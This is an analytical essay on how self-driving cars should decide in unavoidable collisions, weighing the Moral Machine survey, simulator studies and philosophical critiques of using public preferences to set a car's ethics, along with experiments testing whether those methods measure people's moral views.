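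Savulescu and colleagues judge that the preference for sparing the young passes the screening despite the Moral Machine's self-selected sample, because no demographic group reversed it and written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas gave the same results. They also note that people act on similar preferences elsewhere, such as when hospitals consider age in allocating organs.

The preference for sparing younger people can then be compared with three moral theories. It conflicts with Kantian ethics, which gives every person equal dignity, and with the German rules. Utilitarianism supports it, because a younger person usually has more well-being ahead. Contractualism seems to support it too, but only when the difference in remaining life is large enough. In a study of intensive care, participants choosing which of two infants to save favoured the one who would live much longer, but they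 tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. The Moral Machine offered no coin toss, so it could not have revealed this limit.

Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest, subject to further deliberation, that a car might take large differences in age into account but should ignore small ones. For example, it might spare a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Germany would have to change its law to allow the first choice.

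| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Discard |
| Spare the young | Rejects | Supports | Supports if the gap is large | Deliberate further |
| Spare more people | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |

The last row depends on who represents each theory. Savulescu and colleagues' contractualist would save the greater number, but Leben's would drive into four pedestrians to give the worst-off person a slightly better chance. With Leben's version on the panel, support for saving the greater number becomes much more qualified. Public opinion could then be decisive, and it is nearly unanimous in simple cases. In the intensive-care study, 107 of 109 people saved five lives rather than one. The procedure is more convincing when it discards a preference that every theory rejects,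 such as the one for sparing women, because a different panel would probably reject it too.

### Who does the screening

Whoever screens the data has considerable power, because they have to take a moral position at a stage that is supposed to remove only errors. In earlier research by one of the three philosophers, for example, people always chose to save a non-disabled person over a disabled one, even when the disability was mild. A screener who regards disability as a mere difference would call this preference prejudice and remove it before the theories are applied, while one who regards some disabilities as real disadvantages would keep it to be judged against the theories.

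Savulescu and colleagues propose that members of the public deliberate first, in citizens' juries or assemblies where feasible. The public's conclusions then go to a smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people, who should be impartial, well informed and alert to their own biases. This group should reconcile the public's intuitions with the public's principles and leave out its own preferences. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a small group will make the final recommendation, and consider this unavoidable for a technical subject.

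The answer makes the process more accountable, but nobody can fully verify that experts have left their own views out. It would help if they published each preference they removed and why. Savulescu and colleagues do ask that someone later collect the decisions AVs make on the road and audit them against the best ethical theories.

### Extrapolating what people would want

A more ambitious idea is to program what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004 and proposed it as a goal for advanced AI in general. Sołoducha's *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* (2022) applies it to cars and treats the Moral Machine as a direct continuation of Yudkowsky's proposal. Because preferences differ between the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries,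 Sołoducha would extrapolate separately for each cluster. This is meant to earn people's trust, since they might distrust a single set of rules imposed on everyone.

However, Sołoducha treats extrapolation as statistical generalisation from a sample to a population. That shows what more people would say now, whereas Yudkowsky asked what the same people would say after learning and reflecting, which the Moral Machine did not measure. Clustering can also preserve local prejudices, such as the stronger preference for high-status people in more unequal countries.

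Collective reflective equilibrium requires modest idealisation, since participants should understand the question and have time to think about it. It then tests their actual preferences, and anyone can dispute the reasons given for keeping or rejecting them. A full extrapolation would replace those preferences with a prediction. If experts predicted that a better-informed public would stop favouring the young, people who still did would have no obvious way to show that the prediction was wrong.

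## Does the way people act show how a car ought to act?

Collective reflective equilibrium gives public preferences some weight in deciding how a car should behave, and the Osnabrück researchers gave weight to what drivers do in a simulator. In both cases someone has to explain why facts about people should count at all. The Osnabrück argument is the easier one to examine, because it fits into five steps:

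1. People's moral intuitions and behaviour depend on context.
2. To find out how people respond to an unavoidable collision, researchers should therefore study them in that situation.
3. In simulated collisions, people choose consistently enough for a simple model to predict their choices.
4. In an unavoidable collision, a car ought to do what people do.
5. Therefore, a car ought to follow the model.

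Experiments can support the first three premises. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and no experiment in the series tested it. Sütfeld and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that an ethical system for cars should "make decisions in line with those made by humans". They call this an important criterion but do not argue for it.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Philosophers now usually express this as the logical claim that purely descriptive premises cannot entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that most drivers leave cyclists a metre of space does not entail that cars ought to do so, however many drivers researchers record.

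Facts still help determine what a car ought to do. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop and its sensors reach only 30 metres ahead. If a car ought to be able to stop within its sensor range, this car ought to slow down. That moral premise connects the measurements to the conclusion. Facts about people can work in the same way with a bridging premise, the extra moral claim needed to get from "people do this" to "the car ought to do this". Premise 4 is a bridging premise, so the five-step argument is logically valid, but we still need to ask whether there is any reason to believe premise 4.

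### Context and particularism

Keeling's commentary begins with the Osnabrück researchers' conclusion that our ethical intuitions contain no ground truth that holds in every context. They had based this on evidence that people judge similar cases differently. Keeling found the conclusion unclear and read it as particularism, the view that no set of general principles determines the right act in every situation. Generalists believe that such a set exists. Keeling objected that psychological data may not be able to settle this dispute, and that the researchers' proposal for cars depended on settling it.

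The data are compatible with generalism. A generalist could say that people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the stranger because of one general principle, such as a ban on using a person's body as a tool. A generalist could also say that people are wrong about one of the two cases.

Sütfeld and colleagues replied that they took no side on particularism. They had claimed only that intuitions and behaviour vary with context, so anyone who wants to learn about them should reproduce the real situation as closely as possible. This defends premise 2 well. However, they had also argued in their original paper that an ethical system for a given context "should be based on human decisions made in the same context", which is a claim about cars that their reply does not support.

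Particularism would not have done much to justify basing a car's decisions on human behaviour. Particularists think the right act depends on the details of the case, but that is no reason to think a driver judges those details correctly. Many also hold that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. They would have grounds to reject the value-of-life model, because it assigns the boy the same number in every collision.

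### Snap judgements

Keeling's other objection is that the researchers' inference is invalid if they derive what cars ought to do from what people do. If they instead think that drivers' snap judgements determine the right thing to do, they have to explain why. Keeling doubted that they could, because the pressure of a crash impairs people's thinking. A car's designers can think without that pressure, so we can reasonably expect them to make better decisions than drivers.

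The researchers answered that their participants behaved in "qualitatively similar" ways whether they had 1 second or 4 seconds, and that the agreement at 4 seconds was too high for critical thinking to have broken down.

But 4 seconds is little time to think about who should die. The 2017 paper cites an experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which people either answered within 8 seconds or deliberated for three minutes. In high-conflict dilemmas such as the footbridge, the hurried group gave fewer utilitarian answers. Both Osnabrück time limits were shorter than 8 seconds. The participants in the virtual car also heard no arguments. The paper cites work by Paxton and colleagues, who found that persuasive arguments could change people's moral judgements, but only if people had extra time to deliberate.

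The reply also leaves out a difference between the two time limits. In direct choices between a man and a woman, participants with 4 seconds usually sacrificed the man, while participants with 1 second spared him in four cases out of seven. Sütfeld and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that a wish to give socially desirable answers might depend on slower thinking and disappear under pressure. The numbers are far too small to confirm this, but the difference is of the kind that Sütfeld and colleagues later said they had no indication of. Their follow-up study supports them, since it found little difference between a limit of about 4 seconds and unlimited time, although people with unlimited time may still go with their first reaction.

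Agreement among participants shows that their choices were not random, but not that they were right, since people can share a mistake. Most of the agreement was also about putting humans before animals and animals before objects. Keeling's objection to snap judgements therefore still applies to the choices that people argue about.

### The lack of an agreed theory

Keeling would use one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism. Keeling thinks theory would be the better starting point even if a car later refined its ethics by machine learning. Similarly, an engineer who wanted a machine to make good decisions under uncertainty would start from expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, rather than from how ordinary people handle risk.

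The comparison assumes that ethics has an equivalent of expected utility theory. On this point, Sütfeld and colleagues reply convincingly that Keeling names two competing theories and that philosophers have not agreed on either. They also object that utilitarianism would sacrifice innocent bystanders to reduce total harm, might steer the car towards a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and provides no objective way to quantify harm.

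The researchers' complaint about bystanders also applies to their own approach. In the other Osnabrück experiment, by Faulhaber and colleagues, most participants drove onto the pavement and hit one man there to save a larger group in the street. If sacrificing bystanders counts against utilitarianism, it also counts against copying those drivers. The complaint therefore relies on a moral judgement that came from somewhere other than the simulator.

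They have a better argument for using a numerical model. Real situations vary continuously, so a list of strict categories will miss some combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries or become too long to understand. This supports using a numerical model in the car, but it doesn't settle where the numbers should come from.

By the end of the exchange, Sütfeld and colleagues have effectively given up premise 4. They deny wanting to "unreflectively copy human behavior" and describe four uses for human data:

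- guiding the choice between moral theories that contradict each other
- providing initial values where a higher-level rule gives only a direction
- drawing attention to things that theories neglect, such as animals
- showing where a theory conflicts with a society's intuitions, so that people re-examine it

This position is much more defensible. Using data to draw attention to a neglected issue requires almost no premise linking how people act to how a car ought to act, because someone then has to argue about the issue. Using data to choose between ethical theories or to set a number in the software still requires such a premise. If drivers' choices settle whether a car follows utilitarianism or contractualism, the people affected can ask why those choices should have that authority.

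### Excuses and justifications

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish between justifying an act and excusing it. A justified act was right, or at least permissible, while an excused act was wrong, but we do not blame the person who did it. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a deer and hits someone on the pavement. Friends might say that the driver had no time to think, but they would not say that swerving was the right thing to do.

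Sütfeld and colleagues write that drivers in a crash have incomplete knowledge and fractions of a second to decide, so we typically do not blame them for deciding badly. The people who program a car have months to decide. If they turn a driver's mistaken swerve into a rule that thousands of cars will follow, no one can claim the same excuse.

English law distinguished how people act from how they ought to act in a case that Harris (2019) discusses in *The Immoral Machine*. In 1884, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a dying cabin boy and eating him to stay alive. The judges admitted that they might have given in to the same temptation, and the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison, but the rule against killing did not change. Even when judges approve of a killing, they may refuse to set a general rule. Harris notes that a court accepted necessity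 in 2000, when surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins and one would die, but limited its judgement to that case. A car's software, unlike that judgement, has to apply to more than one case.

Some split-second decisions are right, such as braking and steering into an empty lane. But a simulator that records only the chosen lane cannot separate choices that people would defend from choices that they would regret. Researchers could ask participants afterwards whether every car should do the same, and keep only the choices that participants endorsed. The data would then consist of judgements about conduct, so using them would not simply copy how people act.

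People have less excuse for how they act in everyday driving. Someone who passes a cyclist closely to save three seconds usually had time to think, so the recording may show a deliberate choice, but that choice may still be inconsiderate.

### Four possible bridges

There are at least four other bridging premises for human data, each more plausible than premise 4, and each requires different data.

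| Bridging premise | Data needed | Closest data available | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared practice determines what is right | The norms that people hold one another to | Traffic recordings, court decisions | Recordings include conduct that people condemn |
| Intuitions are evidence of what is right | Considered judgements and the reasons for them | Ethicists' verdicts, public workshops | Few people and few driving cases |
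| People have a right to a say | A fair vote of everyone affected | The Moral Machine, government consultations | Respondents selected themselves |
| The public must accept the cars | Attitudes, purchases and use | Surveys about buying AVs | Answers may not predict purchases |

The choice of premise can change the rule. In an invented example, drivers typically leave cyclists 1 metre, but most people criticise a driver who leaves less than 1.3. A panel that has studied crash figures and listened to cyclists settles on 1.6 metres. A vote produces 1.5, and the public would tolerate anything from 1.2 to 1.8. A car that copied the drivers would leave 1 metre, which is too little under all four premises.

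Shared practice is most useful as a guide to conventions. Driving on the left is right in Britain because everyone else does it, and much of merging is similar. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, gives the example of speed limits, which are 130 km/h in France and 90 in Singapore. Different limits can be reasonable where roads differ or people weigh safety, time and freedom differently. But a limit of 100 km/h in a crowded city centre with school crossings would be wrong whatever the local custom. If custom alone determined what was right, nobody could criticise another society's practices or describe any change as moral progress. Custom can therefore help to choose a rule, but only from a range judged acceptable on other grounds.

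Intuitions are better evidence when people have thought about them. In Savulescu's summary, Rawls required people to know the relevant facts, be willing to use logic and discuss the question rationally, and imagine the position of everyone affected. A participant with a few seconds at a virtual wheel meets hardly any of these conditions, and a visitor clicking through 13 cartoons may not meet many more. The relevant facts should include what a car can do. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in a group. Such a car could not act on even a careful judgement about whether to spare a doctor.

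People don't have to be correct to have a right to a say. A fair vote can give the losing side a reason to accept a rule that it considers mistaken. That reason depends on an actual vote, and visitors to the Moral Machine website were only answering dilemmas. They might have answered differently if they had been deciding on a law. Feffer and colleagues examine strategic effects in the system that averages voters' models. Someone who knows that the car will follow the average has more reason to exaggerate their preferences than a visitor to a website does.

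Public acceptance can support a separate moral argument. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people a year. One kind of AV would prevent 90% of these deaths, but only a fifth of drivers would switch to it, so it would save about 18 lives. A second kind would prevent 80% and attract three-fifths of drivers, saving about 48. These invented figures assume that deaths fall in proportion to the share of drivers who switch. Someone could reasonably choose the second kind even if its rule for crashes were morally worse. This argument depends on what people will buy and use, and their moral judgements may be a poor guide to that. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, note that participants in the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues tended to prefer cars that minimise deaths, yet disapproved of regulations that would enforce this.

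### Can a crowd know better than its members?

The philosopher Hubert Etienne argues that averaging people's intuitions does not tell us what is right. Rigley's (2022) summary of Etienne's paper *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* quotes its central claim that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". The Moral Machine's visitors were unusually tech-savvy, and they gave first reactions without reasoning about what was right. Etienne adds that people normally settle such questions by reasoning and debate rather than by counting votes, and that they are entitled to their own opinions. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Etienne calls computational social choice, the field behind the voting system, a great danger for democracies.

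The obvious reply is that combining many people's moral views cancels out individual mistakes, as Conitzer and colleagues argue. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how this could happen. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

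If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, however, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A larger crowd makes a shared prejudice more likely to win. Defenders of aggregation need a reason from outside the votes to think that people are right more often than not. Etienne's claim is too strong about crowds in general, but it is a fair criticism of a survey that gives no independent evidence that its respondents are reliable.

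Etienne would leave ethical decisions to human drivers, because a machine is not a moral agent and letting it decide would break the chain of responsibility. This is impossible when a car has no driver. The car must still position itself somewhere between a cyclist and a truck, and the people who wrote or approved its rule can answer for the result.

### Popularity and permission

Harris attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's creators. First, they find out what the public prefers. Second, they claim that the public accepts those preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they treat the public's agreement as a moral licence. Fourth, they take that licence as permission to program cars that spare or condemn people outside the vehicle. Harris thinks the argument fails at every step.

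The argument assumes that if people agree on a choice, a car may act on it. Harris is right that popularity alone cannot justify this assumption. People's agreement to sacrifice someone else does not give them that person's consent. Harris holds that solving a moral dilemma requires weighing the circumstances against each other and giving persuasive reasons for preferring one outcome, but the Moral Machine recorded preferences without reasons. Its creators have since said that experts should make the rules, so the criticism applies more to the voting system than to their later position.

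Savulescu agrees with Harris about the need for reasons but thinks that public preferences should still count when a liberal democracy makes policy. Harris's own view illustrates a drawback of relying on theory alone. He holds that people's lives have equal value if they want equally to go on living. Savulescu applies this to a coastguard who can reach either one sailor or five before a storm, and concludes that Harris would have to toss a coin. Nearly everyone in the intensive-care study would save the five. Their answers do not refute Harris, but a government that programmed cars to toss a coin would have to give the public a very good explanation.

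Surveys can also lead people to a reason they had missed. Suppose doctors can give 20 more years of life to either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old. A utilitarian who counts years has no preference, and neither does Harris, who thinks people have equal claims until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. In a survey about ventilators, the public strongly favoured the younger patient in such cases. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient may deserve more because that person has lived fewer years. Philosophers can debate that reason, and if it is bad, the preference loses its justification, however popular it is.

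A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, which Hölzer reviews, takes public preferences into account but uses human rights to settle questions that preferences and theories leave open. On age, for example, they find the moral verdict unclear, so they reject favouring the young on the basis of the right to equal treatment. Hölzer replies that this right may only repeat what some of the theories already include. It can also exclude options without determining which of the remaining ones to choose. But it does limit what a majority may permit, which answers part of Harris's worry.

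### Dilemmas as benchmarks

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test cases and a measure of performance. For example, a program that recognises objects in photographs might label 85% of a standard set correctly. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that researchers have started to use moral dilemmas as benchmarks, although dilemmas have no correct labels. A program that agrees with the Moral Machine's respondents 85% of the time has matched average opinion. LaCroix objects to treating this agreement as a measure of how ethical the program is.

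On LaCroix's account, philosophers change the details of a dilemma until people's reactions change, and then look for an explanation. Foot used the trolley case in a discussion of abortion to suggest that duties not to harm people are usually stronger than duties to help them. The conclusion is only that if you react to the cases in this way, this principle may explain why. LaCroix adds that a dilemma has no right answer by design, so a machine cannot pass or fail it.

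Someone who believes there are no objective moral facts might reply that public acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because researchers often present their results as more than a measure of public acceptability. If this practice spreads, a company could call its car "ethical" because it scored high on agreement with a survey.

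LaCroix's warning about labels is sound, but the claim that dilemmas have no right answers is too strong. Some dilemmas are easy to answer even when the answer is hard to explain. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five others, and philosophers use that case as evidence against simple forms of utilitarianism. Developers could similarly test a car on clear cases, such as a child in one lane and a traffic cone in the other. A wrong answer would reveal a serious fault, although a perfect score would be little evidence of how the car would handle difficult cases.

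### Imitating the majority

Génova and colleagues compare the Moral Machine to learning chess by copying grandmasters. A program can learn this way without a definition of winning, but it has to copy good players, whom we can identify in chess because they win. Ethics has no comparable way to identify good decision-makers, so the Moral Machine copies anyone who answers.

Génova and colleagues ask whether a survey used to derive ethical rules from human behaviour should include sadists. Anyone who wants to exclude them must know that cruelty is wrong before collecting any data. The same applies to anyone who corrects a bias that most respondents share, since the correction assumes that the majority can be wrong. They conclude that ethics begins with critical thinking and cannot consist of imitating typical behaviour. They write that people would be outraged if a government told schools to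 teach children to imitate the majority.

One reply is that a car does not need a child's moral education. Génova and colleagues accept that robots might learn to do the right thing without becoming good people, and a cyclist mainly needs the car to do the right thing. Their objection about sadists shows only that some moral judgement has to come before the data. That judgement can be quite modest, because people who disagree about trolley problems generally agree about cruelty. Britain's draft safety principles already set a filter of this kind for developers' data on human driving, without a complete moral theory. Drivers who pass that filter still leave cyclists different amounts of room, so developers need a further reason to prefer one driver's gap to another's.

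## Do the experiments measure people's moral views?

Using people's intuitions as evidence about how a car should act requires experiments that record those intuitions accurately. But a participant's answer may also depend on how the researchers presented the scene, which options they allowed, and whether the participant imagined being inside the car. Researchers can test for these effects by changing one feature of an experiment and seeing whether the answers change.

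### Text and virtual reality

*How does the method change what we measure?* compares six ways of presenting the same kind of choice. In the first of its two studies, 85 people chose which of two possible victims to spare. About half wore a headset and had roughly 4 seconds per choice, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone completed 20 trials with a realistic street scene and 20 with only text and simple symbols. The second study put 93 people in headsets and varied the scene and the time limit.

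Participants spared children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%, and these figures changed little with the method. Apart from extreme time pressure, the clearest difference was that participants in the second study valued elderly people more in the street scene than in text. The word "elderly" may draw attention to age, or the virtual figures may have looked too young. Some participants said they needed longer to tell the elderly figures apart from other adults.

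The researchers also checked whether people treated the task as a game or gave the answers they thought others would approve of. Participants who played a lot of video games chose much like everyone else, and so did those who scored high on a questionnaire about giving socially approved answers.

The researchers conclude that text and virtual reality measure very similar things. Their data rule out a complete change in people's preferences but not a moderate one. On the scale of their statistical model, the preference for sparing children was 9.5, and switching from a screen to a headset could plausibly have changed it by between −2.3 and 4.4.

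*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) found a much larger difference when testing whether people would push the stranger in the footbridge case. Readers can compare this with other experiments using the review by Pucci and Gagliardi. The table shows how many participants chose to sacrifice one person to save more.

| Experiment | Virtual reality | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, 40 people (Francis and colleagues) | 70% | 20% |
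| Footbridge, 62 people (Francis and colleagues) | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge, 107 people | 43% | 31% |
| Trolley switch, 40 people | 95% | 76% |
| Trolley switch, 60 people | 82% | 77% |

In every such comparison in the review, more people made the sacrifice in virtual reality than in text, but the gap ranged from about 5 percentage points to more than 60.

The Osnabrück researchers may have found smaller effects because their participants chose whom to spare in every condition. Francis and colleagues compared what people did in virtual reality with what they judged acceptable in a survey, so they changed both the technology and the question. Someone can push the stranger off the footbridge and still think it was wrong. The footbridge dilemma also makes people choose between saving more lives and following a rule against killing, while a choice between a child and an adult in the road mostly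 does not. The headset may therefore matter less than whether researchers ask people to act or to judge.

### When someone might really get hurt

Nobody gets hurt in virtual reality, so it may not show what people would do if their choice had consequences. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested this with live mice. Each of 192 students entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

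In the laboratory, 16% of students let the shock go to the five mice, while 34% of those who read the description said they would. Most people in both groups chose to divert it, so the written answers matched the majority's choice in the laboratory but showed a minority about twice as large.

The students had also rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten hypothetical dilemmas. These ratings predicted answers to the written mouse dilemma, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relationship). For the students facing live mice, the ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant, but the ratings did predict how much those students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

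Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study could not settle the question, because it had too few participants for that test.

Many students also doubted that the shocks were real. Afterwards, students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, and excluding them did not change the results. Still, a student who thinks the shock is probably fake faces an easier decision than the one the researchers intended.

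The same group later used real shocks and human victims in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), where 794 participants decided whether two people or one other person would receive a painful shock. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest".

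Weak prediction matters most to someone who wants a car to copy what people do. But Bostyn's account also raises a problem for anyone interpreting judgements, because participants gave very different reasons for similar choices. Some refused to actively harm anyone. Others did not want to be responsible and preferred to leave the outcome to fate, and some thought two people would find the pain easier to bear because they had each other.

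*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises researchers' habit of labelling "do something" answers utilitarian and "do nothing" answers deontological. In the shock experiment, a participant who let the pair receive the shock because they had each other for company expressed no view that applies to two pedestrians about to die. Yet a researcher who recorded only the choice would count it as support for a car staying on course.

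### Offering equal treatment

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the Moral Machine's forced choices hid a preference for treating people equally. To test this, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how they wanted AVs programmed, with and without the option of treating both groups equally (described in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, 2024).

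The equal option was the only one that did not mention killing, so some respondents may have thought that choosing it would save everyone. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded that option in a second study of 843 Americans.

| Preferred programming | Two options | Equal option added | Equal option reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the young | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat young and old equally | Not offered | 77.3% | 61.1% |
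| Save more lives | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat larger and smaller groups equally | Not offered | 39.7% | 17.9% |

No more than 4% of respondents wanted to save the old in any version, so the forced choice gets the direction of the preference right. But it greatly overstates how many people want a car to act on that preference. A government that relied on the first column would conclude that almost everyone supports favouring the young, although in the last column a clear majority wanted cars to ignore age.

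The Moral Machine team replied with unpublished data from its website. After the dilemmas, visitors could adjust sliders that summarised their preferences, and a visitor who wanted equal treatment could move a slider to the middle. More than 99% of the 585,531 people analysed moved at least one slider. They moved some weak preferences, such as the one for sparing women, to the middle, but their preferences for sparing humans, larger groups, younger people and people crossing legally remained strong.

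Paulo and colleagues suggest that people who had just made 13 choices may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. The two methods may also measure different things. A slider records how heavily someone weighs age, while Bigman and Gray asked how to program a car. Someone can consider a child's death worse than an old person's and still not want software to discriminate by age. Similarly, a doctor might grieve more for a young patient but treat an old one just as carefully.

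It is also unclear what respondents meant by equal treatment. They may have wanted the car to ignore personal characteristics, or to choose at random. The option is especially hard to interpret when the groups differ in size. Choosing at random between one person and five would kill the five half the time, yet only 0.3% of respondents in the first study wanted to save fewer people. Some respondents may have thought that counting every life equally means saving more lives. The 17.9% who chose equal treatment in the reworded version may therefore include people who would object to a random choice.

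### Buyers, passengers and pedestrians

A similar difference between questions may explain why Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people but preferred to buy cars that protect them. The two answers can be consistent. To use invented figures, suppose each person's yearly risk of death is 6 in a million if every car minimises deaths and 8 in a million if every car protects its passengers. If only one person switches from a car that minimises deaths to a protective one, that person's risk falls from 6 to 5 in a million, and everyone else's rises slightly. That person can sincerely want everyone to have cars that minimise deaths and still be tempted to buy a protective one.

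Approval is therefore better evidence of people's moral views than purchase intentions are. But a government that wants AVs to save lives also needs to know what people intend to buy, because that better predicts which cars will reach the road.

People's moral judgements can also depend on which position they imagine themselves in. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019), 184 people watched virtual crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They saw the car veer each way, picked the more acceptable option and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

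When the car had to endanger one of two groups of pedestrians, the participant's viewpoint made no significant difference, even for those standing in one of the groups. But when the car could avoid pedestrians only by driving off a cliff, the odds that an observer would accept this were about five times the odds for a passenger. If the car could hit a parked van instead, almost everyone preferred that, presumably because the car's passengers were more likely to survive. Krügel and Uhl likewise found no split between passengers and others when the risks were small. Self-interest seems to affect people's judgements mainly when their own lives are clearly at stake.

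The confidence ratings reveal uncertainty that a forced choice hides. In one scenario, the car had to endanger either children or twice as many adults. The researchers' model estimated a 71% chance that participants would prefer to endanger the adults, but their average confidence was only 50. Observers were among the least confident, even though they were uninvolved. A value-of-life model fitted to the choices alone would give hesitant and firm answers equal weight.

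### Different expectations of humans and machines

Copying drivers makes most sense if people want machines to do what they would accept from a human. To test this, Kallioinen and colleagues told some participants that a person was driving and others that the car drove itself. In the virtual-reality study, this made no significant difference to which option people preferred.

They then showed simple animations to 368 people online. In one scenario, the car could continue towards one to four pedestrians, or endanger its only occupant by swerving into a freight train. The table shows how many pedestrians it took for swerving to become significantly more acceptable than with one pedestrian.

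| Participant's viewpoint | Self-driving car | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupant | 2 | 3 |
| Observer | 2 | 4 |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 4 |

The last figure is misleading by itself because participants with a pedestrian's viewpoint already had a 68% chance of preferring that a human driver swerve for one pedestrian, which left less room for an increase.

Kallioinen and colleagues reasonably conclude that people judge humans and machines largely alike, with a somewhat stronger preference for machines to minimise harm. The table suggests that people expect a machine to minimise harm and that they give a human driver more freedom to stay alive. However, Evans and Brandt's objection to the mouse study applies here too, because the table compares the points at which results became statistically significant. For occupants judging a human driver, the result with two pedestrians narrowly missed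 significance (p = 0.06). The overall difference between human drivers and AVs was not significant, although the combined effect of driver, viewpoint and number of pedestrians was (p = 0.03).

In an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues, people programming an AV were more willing to endanger its occupants to protect pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were. The type of car may not fully explain this difference, since a driver is also personally in danger and has to react. But if people do want more altruism from a machine than from a human driver, a car that copies simulator drivers will protect its passengers more than the public thinks it should.

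The size and even the direction of such effects may depend on the setting. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how a decision-maker's role affects moral judgements. When they moved the trolley problem to a more familiar setting, they found the reverse of the effect that earlier researchers had reported.

### Asking the same person again

Someone with a settled moral view should usually give the same answer to a dilemma on another day. This is hard to test in a single session because people remember their answers and may try to be consistent, so Kallioinen and colleagues showed each participant only one viewpoint. A better test would give the same people the same driving dilemmas weeks apart, but none of the experiments described here did this.

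The closest evidence comes from *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026). Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. This time, bags of money lay on the tracks instead of people, and each bag represented another participant's one-dollar bonus. Participants faced 15 versions with different numbers of bags and decided whether to pull a lever to divert the trolley. Dickinson then randomly selected some decisions to determine real payments.

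People's earlier answers significantly predicted their new choices, so at least part of what trolley problems measure lasts for years. But many individuals could still have changed their minds, because the link was found across the whole group. About 80% of participants also came from the extremes of a personality scale, which may have made lasting differences between people easier to detect. The loss of a dollar, which stood in for death, is also a far milder harm.

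Participants in the human shock experiment faced the same choice twice in one session. After watching the victims receive the first shock, about a third changed their decision. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not predict the second. The two findings are compatible, because if four in five people redirected the shock each time and their two choices were unrelated, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% would change their decision.

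Yet most of those who switched did so to share the pain more fairly, so a changed answer can come from a stable principle. A value-of-life model treats each collision separately, so it would count the switch as inconsistent. This limits what single-crash experiments can show about a fleet of cars, whose software affects the same groups of people repeatedly. The public might accept a rule that puts cyclists at greater risk in one situation but object if cyclists were at greater risk in every situation.

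### Judging ordinary traffic

Presentation had much larger effects in the 2026 traffic study by Cecchini and colleagues than in the Osnabrück comparison. Of the ethicists, 231 read the two stories and 226 watched them as video clips. In a second study, 146 students each watched 15 clips from five scenarios on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much each factor raised the average rating on a ten-point scale.

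| Factor | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, immersive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Obeying rather than breaking a rule | −1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Good rather than bad outcome | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Ethicists who read the stories gave the most weight to the outcome, while those who watched the videos gave it almost none, though they presumably still cared about collisions. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the opening scenes, in which a driver was cruel to a child or a dog, may have distracted viewers from what happened later. If so, the ratings partly measure which details people noticed. The students' results for rules and outcomes fall between those of the two groups of ethicists, but the students had different training and saw more scenarios, so immersion alone may not explain their results.

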